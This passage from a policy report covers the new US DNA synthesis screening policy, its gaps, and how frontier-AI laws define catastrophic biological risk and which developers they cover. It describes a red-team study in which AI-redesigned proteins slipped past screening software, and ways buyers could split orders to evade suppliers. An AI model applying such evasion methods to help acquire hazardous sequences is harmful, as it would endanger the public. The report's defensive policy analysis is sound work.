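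The White House first made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences in April 2024. Researchers with grants could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed its framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers declared their own compliance, however, and could choose their own screening software. The framework required them to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, and a stricter rule was due in October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Executive Order 14292 told officials to revise or replace the framework by August 2025. The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

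### How the new policy works

Under NSTM-6, a university laboratory with a federal grant must order genes from an "Adherent Supplier". The health and agriculture departments jointly keep the public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The rule also binds subrecipients, such as a partner laboratory that receives part of the grant.

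The supplier sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener, which is software or an outside service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The screener compares the order with sequences of concern, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST maintains both the list of these sequences and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. A gene often runs to a thousand nucleotides or more, so the 50-nucleotide threshold covers orders for even small pieces of a gene. Screening such short sequences also produces more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches with their dangerous relatives.

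The supplier must also verify the customer's identity. If screening flags an order, the screener reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. The supplier must keep the records for at least eight years, which lets investigators go back and connect several orders when no single one looks suspicious.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesis machines, whose sale the 2024 framework covered. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a new machine must now refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions verified by NIST.

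NIST will also try to fool screeners and suppliers with test orders, so that checks don't depend on what companies report about themselves. The penalties fall mainly on funding recipients, who can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance is also tied to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, which lets whistleblowers sue and keep part of what the government recovers. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with all of them in force by about 11 October 2027.

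### Where screening can still fail

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes the policy will push the industry towards screening everyone, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal *Science*. Esvelt also warns that someone could spread purchases across suppliers so that none of them would see the whole order.

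Because of that weakness, partial coverage protects less than it seems to. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% did so, a buyer who approached five suppliers at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that did not (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Monrad and colleagues recognize this, and also aim to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers are lax. A law requiring every supplier to screen would be more dependable than secrecy.

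Older benchtop machines are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to new machines, but many are already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy these back or take them in exchange, but does not require them to. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch, so no screener would see the work. NIST also has a lot to do in under a year, without assured funding. Because the policy is an executive one, a later president could rewrite it.

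AI could also weaken the screening itself. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft-led test of this danger. The researchers used openly available tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 versions that differed in sequence but might still work. They then ran the genetic code for these versions through four screening systems, the weakest of which missed more than three-quarters of them. The team shared its results with the companies behind the systems before publishing, and after an update the systems caught, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

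The first figure is for the worst system and the second is an average over the most worrying designs, so the improvement was smaller than the figures suggest. The team made none of the proteins and used computer predictions to judge which were likely to function, so some of the designs that passed may have been harmless. Even so, a statute that fixed the screening method in 2022 would have locked in the weakness, while a duty to pass regular tests that an agency can update would have required the fix.

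Developers of biological AI tools could also help DNA suppliers recognise AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in these proteins without degrading their function. Suppliers could not use the mark to recognise proteins from tools that don't apply it, and an attacker would prefer such a tool. Suppliers might still use marks to clear legitimate orders faster and spend more time checking the rest.

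### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening beyond federal grantees. The older is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules for every supplier that sells to US customers, including foreign ones. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill also provides for audits, adversarial tests, and a review of biosecurity powers across the government.

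The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Its stated purpose is to make synthesis more secure "in interstate and foreign commerce", which could allow rules on American suppliers' exports as well as their domestic sales. AEI describes the Senate bill as aimed at protecting the American market.

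NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. Its version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether the customer is American or foreign. Commerce would have a year to write the rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners against a range of sequences, including AI-designed ones. Since both bills lapse on 3 January 2027, NTI is aiming for a new bill early in the next Congress. H.R. 3029 would be easier to pass, and the House Science Committee approved it by voice vote in April 2025. But it would only produce voluntary standards, which would add little now that NSTM-6 has gone further.

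The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers across the European Union to screen orders, whoever pays for the research. The proposal is broader than NSTM-6 and closer to S. 3741, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers and customers to follow similar practices voluntarily. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers of listed equipment and special biological agents to register their purchases so that officials can trace them. It also requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research, but the law itself does not specify how DNA suppliers should screen orders.

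American rules may have more effect abroad than any treaty would. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep their American customers. Hopkins also warns that regulated companies could gain too much influence over the rules. That risk is at least as great with AI, because developers hold so much of the expertise.

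### Regulating DNA suppliers or AI developers

On 3 June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI joined scientists and former officials in an open letter to Congress. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*, they asked for a law in the current session that would require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and record-keeping so that investigators can trace those orders. They urged states to build on the existing federal guidelines in the meantime.

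The signatories conceded that the evidence on AI and biological weapons is "genuinely mixed", but argued that the knowledge barrier could erode and that Congress should act before it does. Mixed evidence is a weaker objection to screening than to most AI rules, because screening would be useful even if AI added nothing to the risk. People could misuse synthetic DNA before chatbots existed.

Requiring screening of DNA orders has other advantages. Unlike a question to a model, a DNA order contains a specific sequence that software can compare with known hazards. Screening also works whichever model the attacker used, including open-weight models. The burden on honest customers can be light, because most orders don't match any known hazard.

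The AI executives asked Congress to regulate an industry other than their own, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the request too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which one of the organisers wrote. NTI also says that major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole market. These companies already pay for screening and lose business to competitors that do not.

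Screening synthetic DNA orders is not a substitute for duties on developers. It helps only at the acquisition stage, and only when the attacker buys synthetic DNA. Someone who obtains a natural organism or extracts a toxin places no order to screen. Screening also doesn't limit the help a model can give with failed experiments.

Suppose that 60% of attempts depend on bought DNA and that screening stops 80% of those. Screening would then stop 48% of all attempts, and 52% would get through. If safeguards on AI models stopped half of the remainder, 26% would get through. Nobody knows the real figures, and the two controls are not fully independent, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the other. But the example shows why a good control at one point is a poor reason to do without a second. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall,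 McQuade and colleagues (2026), likewise treats AI models, biological data and synthesis screening as parts of prevention.

The letter's main argument is that voluntary DNA screening is no longer sufficient, because responsible suppliers do it and others do not. This also applies to the people who signed the letter, since federal law leaves frontier developers in much the same position, with testing and safeguards voluntary. Anyone who accepts the argument for DNA suppliers needs a reason to reject it for AI developers. The best available reason is that a developer's duty is harder to define, because there is no equivalent of a matching DNA sequence to check for. That is a reason to draft the duty carefully and let an agency update the tests.

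Congress does not have to choose between the two laws, since they would apply to different companies and neither depends on the other. If it could pass only one in 2027, the screening law would probably be the better choice, because the duty is clear, the industry wants it, and NSTM-6 has already told NIST to build the system needed to carry it out.

### What an AI law can borrow

Existing regimes offer drafters tested tools such as licensing, vetting and inspection. These make someone answerable before any harm occurs, without proof of intent, and none requires the dangerous thing to be an organism. NSTM-6 adds a more recent approach, in which a public agency sets a test, tries to beat the companies' defences and updates the test as technology changes. That agency, NIST, could do both this and the testing of AI models, because the federal centre that tests them is part of NIST. Both jobs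 would then depend on its budget.

Lists of controlled organisms and rules on physical custody are hard to apply to AI models. A list works for organisms because each has a name and someone can check whether a lab holds it. A model's dangerous ability is mixed in with its general knowledge of biology, and a list of forbidden topics would miss a newly designed biological agent while blocking a good deal of teaching. The closest workable equivalent to a list may be control over biological training data, which a later section covers. A developer has something like physical custody of a model while it keeps the weights on its own servers, but loses it once it publishes them.

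**Which features of biosecurity law carry over to AI**

| Feature | Existing example | Does it carry over? | What changes for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or registration | Select agent laboratories; export licences | Yes | Registering a developer is simple; licensing each model means a new decision for every version |
| Vetting of people | FBI checks on laboratory staff | Yes | It would apply to staff who can reach the weights, and perhaps to users of the most sensitive functions |
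| Inspection | Visits to select agent laboratories | Yes | Inspectors would examine test results, safeguards and computer security |
| Adversarial testing | NIST's planned test orders | Yes | Testers need expert judgement, because few dangerous answers match a known sequence |
| Records and reports | Eight-year records; reports of flagged orders | Partly | Conversations reveal far more about people than DNA orders do |
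| Conditions on federal money | NSTM-6; research oversight | Weakly | Large developers earn most of their money from private customers |
| Bans that require intent or knowledge | 18 U.S.C. 175 | Weakly | A developer rarely knows what any one user intends |
| Fixed lists of agents | Select agent list; Australia Group lists | No | Dangerous ability is not tied to named organisms |
| Physical custody | Locked laboratories and freezers | No, once weights are public | Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them |

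## Defining the harm and the developers covered

A duty on AI developers applies only to the harms the law describes and the companies it covers. If the law defines harm too narrowly, a developer can decide that its model's help with biology does not count. Coverage that is too narrow leaves some developers with no duties, however dangerous their models are.

### What counts as a catastrophe

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, supplied most of the wording that later American laws use. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model behaving in one of several listed ways. The one relevant to biology is providing "expert-level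 assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. The definition requires both the harm and the listed behavior, although *California's SB 53*, a summary of the law by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists them as alternatives.

New York's RAISE Act originally required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that with California's definition almost word for word, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The change matters because even serious risks of catastrophe are rarely probable. For example, a 1% chance that a model leads to 10,000 deaths would fail the old test, even though that is 100 expected deaths.

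None of the American texts defines "materially contribute". In ordinary legal usage, a material contribution is a more than trivial cause of the harm, but it need not be the only one. That meaning suits biological risk, because the attacker does most of the work and the model only improves the odds. Suppose a model raises the share of attempts that succeed from 5% to 8%. Five of every eight successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so the model probably made no difference to any particular one. A law that required proof that the attack would have failed without the model could therefore miss this model, even though it increases the number of successful attacks by 60%.

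An earlier version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Any threshold will exclude some real attacks. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people and made 17 others ill in the United States, far below either figure. The threshold probably matters little before a model's release, because a model that could help someone harm 40 people could usually help them harm 400. It matters more after an attack, when it helps determine whether the developer has to report what happened.

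The alternative threshold of $1 billion suits an attack on crops or livestock, which are property. It measures an epidemic poorly, because much of the cost would be medical care and lost work. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act also exclude falls in the value of shares.

The words "single incident" create another gap. Five attacks that each injured 20 people would harm 100 in total, but none would reach the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June 2026 draft of the federal bill left these words out. The sponsors added them to the FRONTIER Act in July. A new bill could count a connected series of attacks as one incident.

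The EU uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of casualties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for the most advanced models, lists as one such risk that a model will help cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. A model can create this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, or by making their weapons much more harmful. The Code also names more stages of an attack than the American definitions do, including design and acquisition. SB 53 refers to help with "creation or release", so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover advice on acquiring material.

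Using a casualty figure instead of a word like "significantly" adds less precision than it appears to, because no developer can predict whether an attack would injure 45 people or 55. The EU wording is about how much easier the model makes the task, which developers can at least try to measure.

### Help built from public information

The American texts all exclude information that is already public "in a substantially similar form", provided the source is not another foundation model (a model trained on broad data for many uses). The exclusion is sensible, because without it a developer might have to treat a textbook chapter as a hazard if its model can repeat it. But much of the help a beginner needs is gathering, explaining or correcting public knowledge.

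Gathering published information probably still counts as dangerous help, because an ordered plan that draws on forty public papers may not exist anywhere else. Explaining a published method is a more doubtful case, because a simplified account may closely resemble an existing textbook or video. Correcting someone's work most clearly counts, because advice on why one person's experiment failed depends on details that no publication contains. A developer could still reply that the principle behind the advice is in every laboratory manual. The main definition applies to "assistance" but the exclusion applies to "information", and the texts do not include an explanation of how to separate the two.

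This ambiguity matters because much of a model's value to a beginner seems to come from finding and explaining the right source, as the study by Zhang and colleagues suggested. If the exclusion is read broadly, the law would not cover that help.

The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, drops "expert-level" and refers instead to "assistance that is not publicly available". Dropping the old phrase makes sense because it could mean either help as good as an expert would give or help that makes the user perform like an expert. The two meanings can lead to different conclusions, since models outscore virologists on hard questions, but the beginners who used them in the Active Site laboratory trial did not become experts.

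The replacement has a worse problem because the phrase "not publicly available" isn't limited to sources other than foundation models, as the bill's exclusion is. If an open-weight model that anyone can download gives the same advice, another developer could argue that the advice is publicly available and therefore creates no catastrophic risk. The definition would then cover less as these models improved. A court might reject this argument because it would make the limit in the exclusion almost pointless. Drafters can remove the doubt by repeating the limit in the main definition.

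A developer could also cite the FRONTIER Act's wording to justify assessing only novel weapons, arguing that published work already describes the known ones. Its assessment could then leave out everything covered by CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

A better definition would count any help that materially increases someone's ability to make or release a weapon, compared with what they could do using sources other than AI models. It would exempt individual public facts but state that selecting, combining, explaining and correcting those facts can count. This definition is harder to apply, because measuring the increase requires trials with people. Critics could object that it covers ordinary teaching, but developers would not have to refuse students' questions, because the definition determines which risks they must assess across a whole model and does not make any particular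 answer unlawful.

### Three cases under each definition

The examples in the table show the differences. In each, a person who intends an attack uses a frontier model. The attacks in the first two rows could kill several hundred people.

**How each definition would treat three kinds of help**

| What the model does | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers published papers into one plan and explains it to a beginner | Plan probably counts; simple explanations may not | Uncertain, because everything in the plan is public | Counts if it significantly lowers the barrier |
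| Works out why a trained person's experiment keeps failing | Probably counts | Probably counts, unless help from open-weight models makes it "publicly available" | Counts if it significantly lowers the barrier |
| Gives expert help with an attack that could injure at most 30 people and damage little property | Does not count | Does not count | Uncertain; no casualty figure, but the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market |

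The EU definition is the broadest, but unlike the American ones, it limits systemic risks to those specific to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A developer could therefore argue that dangerous help is not a systemic risk if many older models also give it.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

A law also has to identify which developers must look for these risks, and most laws start with the amount of compute used to train a model. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act cover general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25.

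For estimating training compute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that works for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes

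6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose a developer trains a model using about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly ten times the EU threshold but just under the American one of 10^26. If the developer then trains the model further, using 20% more compute, the total rises to about 1.15 × 10^26. The model becomes a frontier model under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, which all count later training by the developer. Just over 4% more compute would have been enough to cross the threshold. If a law counted only the original run, a developer could avoid being covered by doing more of the training afterward.

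The Commission's guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, found by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed used and the length of the run. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of capacity, the original training takes about 139 days. A regulator could compare that figure with a cloud provider's records.

Small errors matter, however, when an estimate is near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. For 9.6 × 10^25, that margin runs from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. The American definitions don't specify a method or a margin, so two developers with identical models could reach different conclusions about whether the law applies to them.

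A model can also contain more knowledge than its training compute suggests. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, and the small one may acquire much of the larger one's knowledge of biology. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce the answers, unless the answers are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The American definitions do not mention distillation.

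These laws also usually won't cover a company that modifies another developer's model. Under the EU guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the model in the example, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, and a modification that makes a model more dangerous could take far less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. This matters most for open-weight models, which a later section discusses.

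The EU's lower threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many models. The experts who drafted the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but they warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing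 it.

Raising the compute threshold would exempt companies whose models pose little danger, but it would also exempt developers of any dangerous models between the old threshold and the new one, because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

### Revenue and spending tiers

American laws also consider company size and give larger developers more duties. Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write and follow a safety framework. New York originally identified large developers by compute, but its 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

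**Which models and developers each measure covers**

| Measure | Models | Developers with extra duties | Who can change the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | General-purpose, above 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department |
| RAISE Act | General-purpose, above 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |
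| FRONTIER Act | General-purpose, above 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise it |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose, presumed above 10^25; the Commission can add others | No size tier; simpler compliance for small firms | The Commission |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None | The Commerce Secretary |
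| S. 5616 (2024, lapsed) | Above 10^26, and either general-purpose or designed for subjects including biology | None | Congress, with advice every two years |

A developer's revenue is not closely related to how dangerous its models are, though it is easy to verify and identifies companies that can afford compliance staff. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of investors' money on AI in three years and earned $10 million would not be a large developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition, which requires both revenue and spending above the thresholds. It could therefore release one of the most capable models without having to write a safety framework.

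Drafters could fix this by covering developers whose revenue or spending exceeds the threshold, instead of requiring both. The change would not affect small companies, because a small company would not have spent $1 billion on AI. But spending is harder to verify than revenue, because it is spread across salaries, chips and cloud contracts, and a developer within a larger group can allocate costs in different ways. The FRONTIER Act reduces the allocation problem by counting affiliates together.

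The accounting period also affects how soon a law covers a fast-growing company. California's law uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales take off in January 2027 would not become a large developer there until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act recalculates on the first day of every month, which suits an industry where a company can go from its first product to billions in revenue quickly.

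### Designation and capability triggers

A compute threshold will sometimes exclude a dangerous model, so a law can let a regulator designate individual models that fall below it. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

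A developer whose model is above the threshold can also try to show that the model should be exempt, for example with benchmark results. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption, because the underlying risk remains and someone has to keep managing it. This rule is sound for biological risks because safeguards can fail.

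Designation makes a law harder to evade, but it gives a regulator considerable discretion over individual companies. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how that discretion can go wrong when the government publishes no criteria and gives no hearing. Under the EU procedure, the Commission gives reasons, and a developer has a right to be heard before the Commission rejects its case for exemption.

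The standard for EU designation is less suitable because it is relative. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when its general abilities look ordinary. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, but it left that problem to later legislation.

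A capability trigger would address the danger directly by covering any model that reaches a set level on biological tests or measurably improves people's results. But nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it, and if only a bad result creates duties, developers have a reason not to test. A compute trigger avoids these problems. It also does well on three qualities that SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider when it reviews the definitions: early warning for developers, simplicity and outside verification.

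Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together than separately. A law could require a short set of biological tests for any model above a fairly low compute threshold, and the results could determine whether the developer has further duties. The tests would have to be hard enough to separate the leading models, which the current questions on human pathogens barely do. A regulator could then designate a model below the threshold as covered if the regulator had published evidence that the model was as dangerous as those above it.

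### Biological AI tools

None of the general-purpose definitions does much about biological AI tools. Evo 2, one of the genome models described earlier, is very large for such a tool. Its biggest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, each of which counts as a token. The formula gives roughly

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

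That is about one forty-fifth of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the European one. Many tools that design individual proteins took far less computation to train. Training a tool with 500 million parameters on 500 billion tokens would take only 1.5 × 10^21 operations.

Lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to cover these tools, because the laws apply only to general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text, as a criterion. They exclude a specialised weather model even if its training took 10^24 operations, and would probably exclude a model that produces only DNA sequences for the same reason.

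Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report any such model to the government if they used more than 10^23 operations to train it. Evo 2's training used about 22 times that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.

A future law could restore the 10^23 threshold with some changes. The smaller tool in the example would still fall far below it. The threshold would also exclude models trained on protein structures or laboratory measurements instead of sequences, and models trained on a large biological dataset combined with an even larger amount of ordinary text. It would cover some large tools that are useful only for harmless work, such as breeding crops.

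Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate in December 2024, and it lapsed the following month. The bill covered any model "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", whether or not it was general-purpose, but only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A tool like Evo 2 would have needed about 45 times as much training compute to be covered.

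It would work better to combine the two. A law could apply a compute threshold of 10^23 or lower to biological models, but cover only those that can do something specific and dangerous, such as designing changes to a virus that infects people. "Relating to biology" is much too broad for such a low threshold, because it would include software that identifies birds. An agency would have to keep the list of dangerous functions up to date, and might have to keep parts of it confidential. No practical compute threshold would include the smallest tools, but controls on training data, which a later section covers, could reach them.

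### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security review its thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

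To see the effect, suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes C operations today, and that the amount needed halves every h years. A line at 10^26 stops covering new models with that capability after about

h × log₂(C ÷ 10^26) years.

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a capability currently needs 2 × 10^26. If the amount needed halves every year, new models with the capability fall outside the law after one year, or after two years if it halves every two years. At the faster rate, a capability that needs 10^27 operations today would stay covered for about 3.3 years, but raising the threshold to 10^27 would end that coverage at once. To keep covering a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 within five years if the amount halves every year.

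The one-way rule still has some advantages. Small companies can be confident that an official will not suddenly extend the law to them, and Congress keeps control over any expansion. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as developers use more compute. The rule would do little harm if danger always came from the largest models.

Lowering the compute threshold to 3 × 10^24 operations also has drawbacks. It would cover many more companies, including foreign ones that an American agency would struggle to supervise. By the time so little compute is enough to train a model with a dangerous capability, someone will probably have published such a model, and screening DNA synthesis orders may do more good than another duty on developers.

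Even so, Congress should probably allow thresholds to be lowered as well as raised. It could limit the power to lower a threshold by requiring published evidence that models below it give dangerous help, and by setting a floor that only Congress could change. The FRONTIER Act already delays any change for at least 180 days after publication, which would give newly covered companies time to prepare. Alternatively, a power to designate individual models would avoid extending the law to every model of a similar size.

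### Small firms and universities

The compute threshold exempts most small organisations from the main American laws. On chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of capacity, the 9.6 × 10^25-operation training run in the example takes about 67 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $133 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. A company that can pay this can also afford to write a safety framework, and very few university groups could pay it.

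At the EU's threshold, the same calculation gives about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. This helps explain the pressure from France and Germany. The Code of Practice allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms, which may be exempt from some reporting. That seems better than exempting them entirely, because the harm a model can do does not depend on how many people its developer employs.

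Costs will change, however. If the price of compute fell by three-quarters, a training run at the American compute threshold would cost about $35 million, and a law written for a few very large companies would begin to affect smaller ones. Spending thresholds in dollars would still exempt those smaller firms from the heavier duties. This is the best argument for having a size test as well as a compute threshold, provided that rich laboratories with little revenue cannot use it to avoid those duties.

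New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research on AI models, along with a state-backed research consortium called Empire AI. A university in Massachusetts would not qualify, even for the same work. It is also unclear whether releasing a finished model to the public counts as research. An exemption that covered experiments inside any university, but ended when the university gave outsiders access to the model, would protect research without giving developers a way to avoid the law.

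The burden on universities is a much larger concern for biological AI tools, because academic groups build many of them. Requiring a small project to write a company-style safety framework and hire auditors could end it. A short questionnaire about what a tool can design would take far less work, and an agency could require a full assessment only where the answers raised concern. If the questionnaire took ten hours, completing it for all 1,107 tools in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite would take about 11,000 hours, or six to seven years of one person's work, spread over 76 countries.

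## Requiring developers to publish and follow a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Publishing and following one is the duty that legislatures have most often imposed on frontier developers. CSIS found some version of this duty in all nine measures it compared. Companies had already started doing this voluntarily. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published plans, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

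### What the framework must cover

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to cover ten topics in their safety frameworks, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The four that matter most for biological weapons are the thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow, the review of both before release or extensive internal use, and the use of outside evaluators. The others are industry standards, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The list doesn't include any specific biological test or safeguard.

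The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics but requires more detail. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows California's wording.

Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) lists nine topics that a developer's safety framework must cover, but the list has a drafting gap. It requires developers to explain how they review "such mitigation" before releasing a model, but has no separate item on which mitigations they apply and when. State laws include that item, and a new bill should restore it.

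In the EU Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, developers commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, includes headings that no American list has, such as monitoring after release and resource allocation. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

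**How each measure treats the framework**

| Measure | What the developer must write | Who sets minimum contents | Who holds the unredacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How it "approaches" ten topics | The legislature, as a list of topics | The developer, for five years |
| RAISE Act | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | The legislature; a state office can add reporting requirements | The developer, for five years |
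| Illinois SB 315 | How it "approaches" the same ten, from 2028 | The legislature, as a list of topics | The developer, for five years; auditors can see it |
| FRONTIER Act | How it "carries out" nine topics | A Commerce Department official, by regulation | The developer and the official |
| EU Code of Practice | A state-of-the-art plan to keep risks acceptable | The Code | The developer and the EU's AI Office |

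### What developers must publish with each model

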